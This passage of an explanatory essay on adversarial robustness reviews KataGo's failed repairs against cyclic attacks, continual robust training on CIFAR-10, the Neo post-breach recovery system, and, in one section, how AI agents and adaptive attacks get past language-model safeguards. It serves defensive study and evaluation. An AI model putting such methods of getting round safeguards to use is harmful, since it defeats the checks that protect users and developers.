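KataGo's developer had used only a little adversarial training, so Tseng and colleagues tried much more. They started from the June 2022 network and ran nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that opponent stopped improving. They then trained the opponent further against the new KataGo.

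Each repair worked against the attack it targeted. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each new opponent at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against earlier ones. But the final opponent still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used 26% as much computation as the defended system, whose total includes training the opponents used to improve it.

The nine rounds did make some attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent from a very early version of the original attack, without letting it practise on the intermediate networks. Using about 5% as much computation as the defended system, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits its training stopped making progress and it won only 4%, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the undefended network.

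The defence also reduced KataGo's ordinary playing strength. With equal search, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the network that had gone through all nine rounds. The rules of Go do not require this trade-off, since the aim is always to win.

Every attack in these rounds was cyclic, but the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it varied. People find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. New opponents could usually beat the older networks as well as the one they trained against, so they were probably exploiting weaknesses that had been there from the start. This suggests that repair never caught up because $N$ was large, and there is little sign that $r$ was. Even the gift attack may exploit an old weakness that nobody had found.

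As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness against rings. They trained it from scratch to about the level of the best human players, but the weakness remained. The original attack won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining, and an adapted version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Adapting the attack took about 409 processor-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

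KataGo has continued training since 2024, so these win rates don't describe its current networks, but the amount of computation each side used is still informative. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually teach a Go program a general defense. The defender would first need a way to find varied attacks with much less computation.

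### Learning one type of attack after another

In the Go experiments, KataGo's training data included games from earlier rounds. Without such data, a network can lose its old defences. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured this loss on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. They adversarially trained the network against $\ell_2$ changes, then briefly retrained it three times as they introduced image warping, $\ell_\infty$ changes and colour shifts in turn. The table shows the network's accuracy when each retraining used only the newest attack. The last column is union accuracy over all four attacks.

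| Latest training | Clean | $\ell_2$ | Warping | $\ell_\infty$ | Colour shifts | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| Warping | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% |
| Colour shifts | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |

After three repairs, an attacker who could choose among the four types of attack still succeeded on more than 97% of pictures. The network had become resistant to warping, then lost almost all of that resistance. A developer who tested only the newest attack would have seen an improvement after each repair.

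Dai and colleagues reduce forgetting by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\max_{x'}\big\|h(x')-h(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of class scores for the original picture, and $x'$ is any version of it that the current attack allows. The penalty is the greatest distance the attack can move the scores, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. They prove that the difference between a network's average losses under two attacks is limited by the sum of these distances for both attacks, plus an allowance for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, a network that resists one should largely resist the other.

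When they retrained only on warping, the penalty reduced the loss of $\ell_2$ robustness from 24 points to less than 8. The penalty works better when combined with training on earlier attacks. The next table compares the final networks. "Mixed practice" uses one known attack for each batch of pictures and more often picks the attacks that currently cause the most errors.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy, four attacks | Total training time |
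|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41% | 2.49% | 16.1 hours |
| Mixed practice | 86.64% | 29.44% | 15.7 hours |
| Mixed practice with the penalty | 87.62% | 34.92% | 26.9 hours |
| Worst known attack on each picture | 83.64% | 36.02% | 26.8 hours |
| One new network, worst of all four attacks | 84.30% | 37.44% | 61.1 hours |

Repeated repair can therefore greatly improve accuracy against a known list of attacks. Training on the worst known attack raised union accuracy from 1.24% to 36.02%, almost as high as that of a new network trained on all four. The penalty gives higher clean accuracy and makes later updates faster. The final update took 3.4 hours with the penalty and mixed training, against 8.5 hours for the worst-attack method. Most of the extra time goes into the initial training.

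That initial training also produced much of the benefit. Before any updates, the network trained with the penalty had 31.27% union accuracy over all four attacks, although it had been trained on only one. Training it to resist warping then reduced this to 15.29%, because the network became weaker against $\ell_\infty$ changes. A repair can therefore undo protection against an attack that the developer does not yet know about. Later updates raised union accuracy to 34.92%.

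The results don't show that possible attacks are running out. In a wider test with twelve attack types, networks trained only on $\ell_2$ changes had union accuracies of 0.10% without the penalty and 5.94% with a weaker version of it. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training a new network worked better than updating the old one. Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best in general.

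### Replacing a stolen network

Some developers may prefer to replace a network after each breach. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presents Neo, a system for owners whose network leaks from a server. A thief with the weights can design white-box attacks, many of which also work on a replacement trained for the same task. In the paper's tests, attacks designed on leaked versions succeeded against the next version 86.6% of the time when it had no filter.

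Neo trains each new version on the original data plus artificial pictures unrelated to the task, with a different set for each class and version. This slightly changes how each version responds to unusual inputs. Neo then compares the new version's loss on every input with that of each leaked version:

$$\Delta(x)=\max_j\big[\ell(F_{\text{new}}(x),y)-\ell(F_j(x),y)\big]$$

Here $F_j$ is a leaked version and $y$ is the new version's answer. An attacker tunes an adversarial example to the leaked version, so its loss on that version is unusually low. Neo rejects an input if the difference between its losses on the new and leaked versions is above a threshold. Ordinary pictures have similar losses on all versions, so most of them pass.

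Shan and colleagues counted how many breaches Neo could withstand before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time. Across four image tasks and three attacks, the averages ranged from 7.1 to 10.9. Other methods adapted for the same purpose withstood fewer than two. The most effective of seven adaptive attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 average from 7.1 to 5.4. Shan and colleagues designed all seven themselves in 2022, and today a defender could also have AI agents look for stronger attacks.

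Neo's protection weakened over repeated breaches because the attacker kept every stolen version of the model. An adversarial example that fools seven versions is less closely tuned to any one of them, so it is harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, Neo's filter stopped 99.8% of PGD attacks after one breach but only 81% after seven. Prediction time also rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds because Neo has to run all the stolen versions as well as the new one.

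Neo's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.4%, against 92.1% for a standard network. Its largest drawback is that, in these results, the filter wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary inputs. When Shan and colleagues allowed no false alarms, Neo withstood only about four breaches. Neo gives the owner time to secure the server, but each version is still vulnerable to anyone who steals it.

### Updating language-model safeguards

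Developers of language models go through a similar cycle when they update a safeguard after someone reports a way around it. Blocking the reported attack is often easier than blocking attacks adapted to the updated safeguard. Most of the defences in the *AutoDojo* tests stopped a fixed attack but not an adaptive one.

Finding new attacks can also become easier while the safeguard stays the same. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, skilled people still did better than automated attacks, but five months later the AI agents in *Claudini* improved on existing attack algorithms without human help.

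These experiments tested attacks on fixed safeguards, so they do not measure what a developer gains from repeated updates. To measure that gain, a developer could give the old and new versions to equally skilled testers with the same tools, and compare how long each group takes to find an attack that works reliably. Blocking every recorded attack would not be enough to show that the new version is harder to attack, because KataGo also did well against the attacks it had practised against.

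### Whether a higher attack cost is enough

If no sequence of repairs removes every weakness, a defender can still hope to make attacks too expensive. Suppose an attack costs $F$ to develop and $c$ each time someone uses it, and succeeds in a share $s$ of attempts. If attackers can use it $n$ times before the defender blocks it, the average cost per success is

$$\frac{F/n+c}{s}$$

Suppose an attack costs \$10,000 to develop and \$1 per use, and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender blocks it after ten uses, each success costs the attacker about \$1,250. If the defender blocks it after 10,000 uses, each success costs \$2.50. Blocking an attack twice as fast therefore helps about as much as making it twice as expensive to develop. Either cost would deter a spammer who earns a few cents per message, but not a thief who expects \$100,000 from a single success.

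Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, explains why persistent attackers may still win. They can keep probing a defence, learn from each other's successes and reuse tricks that work on several networks. They may also need to succeed only once, while the defence has to work every time. Researchers found, for example, a string of characters that could make a highly accurate antivirus program accept many malicious files. Hoffman therefore recommends combining different systems, including some that don't use machine learning, so that one failure does less damage.

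A low attack success rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the limit used to judge Neo, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender does much better if failed attempts reveal the attacker or if each attempt requires substantial resources.

Hoffman's argument is stronger for neural networks than for ordinary software. AI tools make it easier for both attackers and defenders to find software bugs, but a developer can often fix a bug permanently, as Mozilla is trying to do. When attacks on networks become easier to find, defenders also get more examples for training, but the Go results show that a repair may help little against the next variation. Making attacks harder is enough when attackers gain little from each success and the defender can detect and block new attacks quickly.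 When one success could cause severe harm, the defender should assume that a determined attacker will eventually get past the network, and limit what that attacker can do next.
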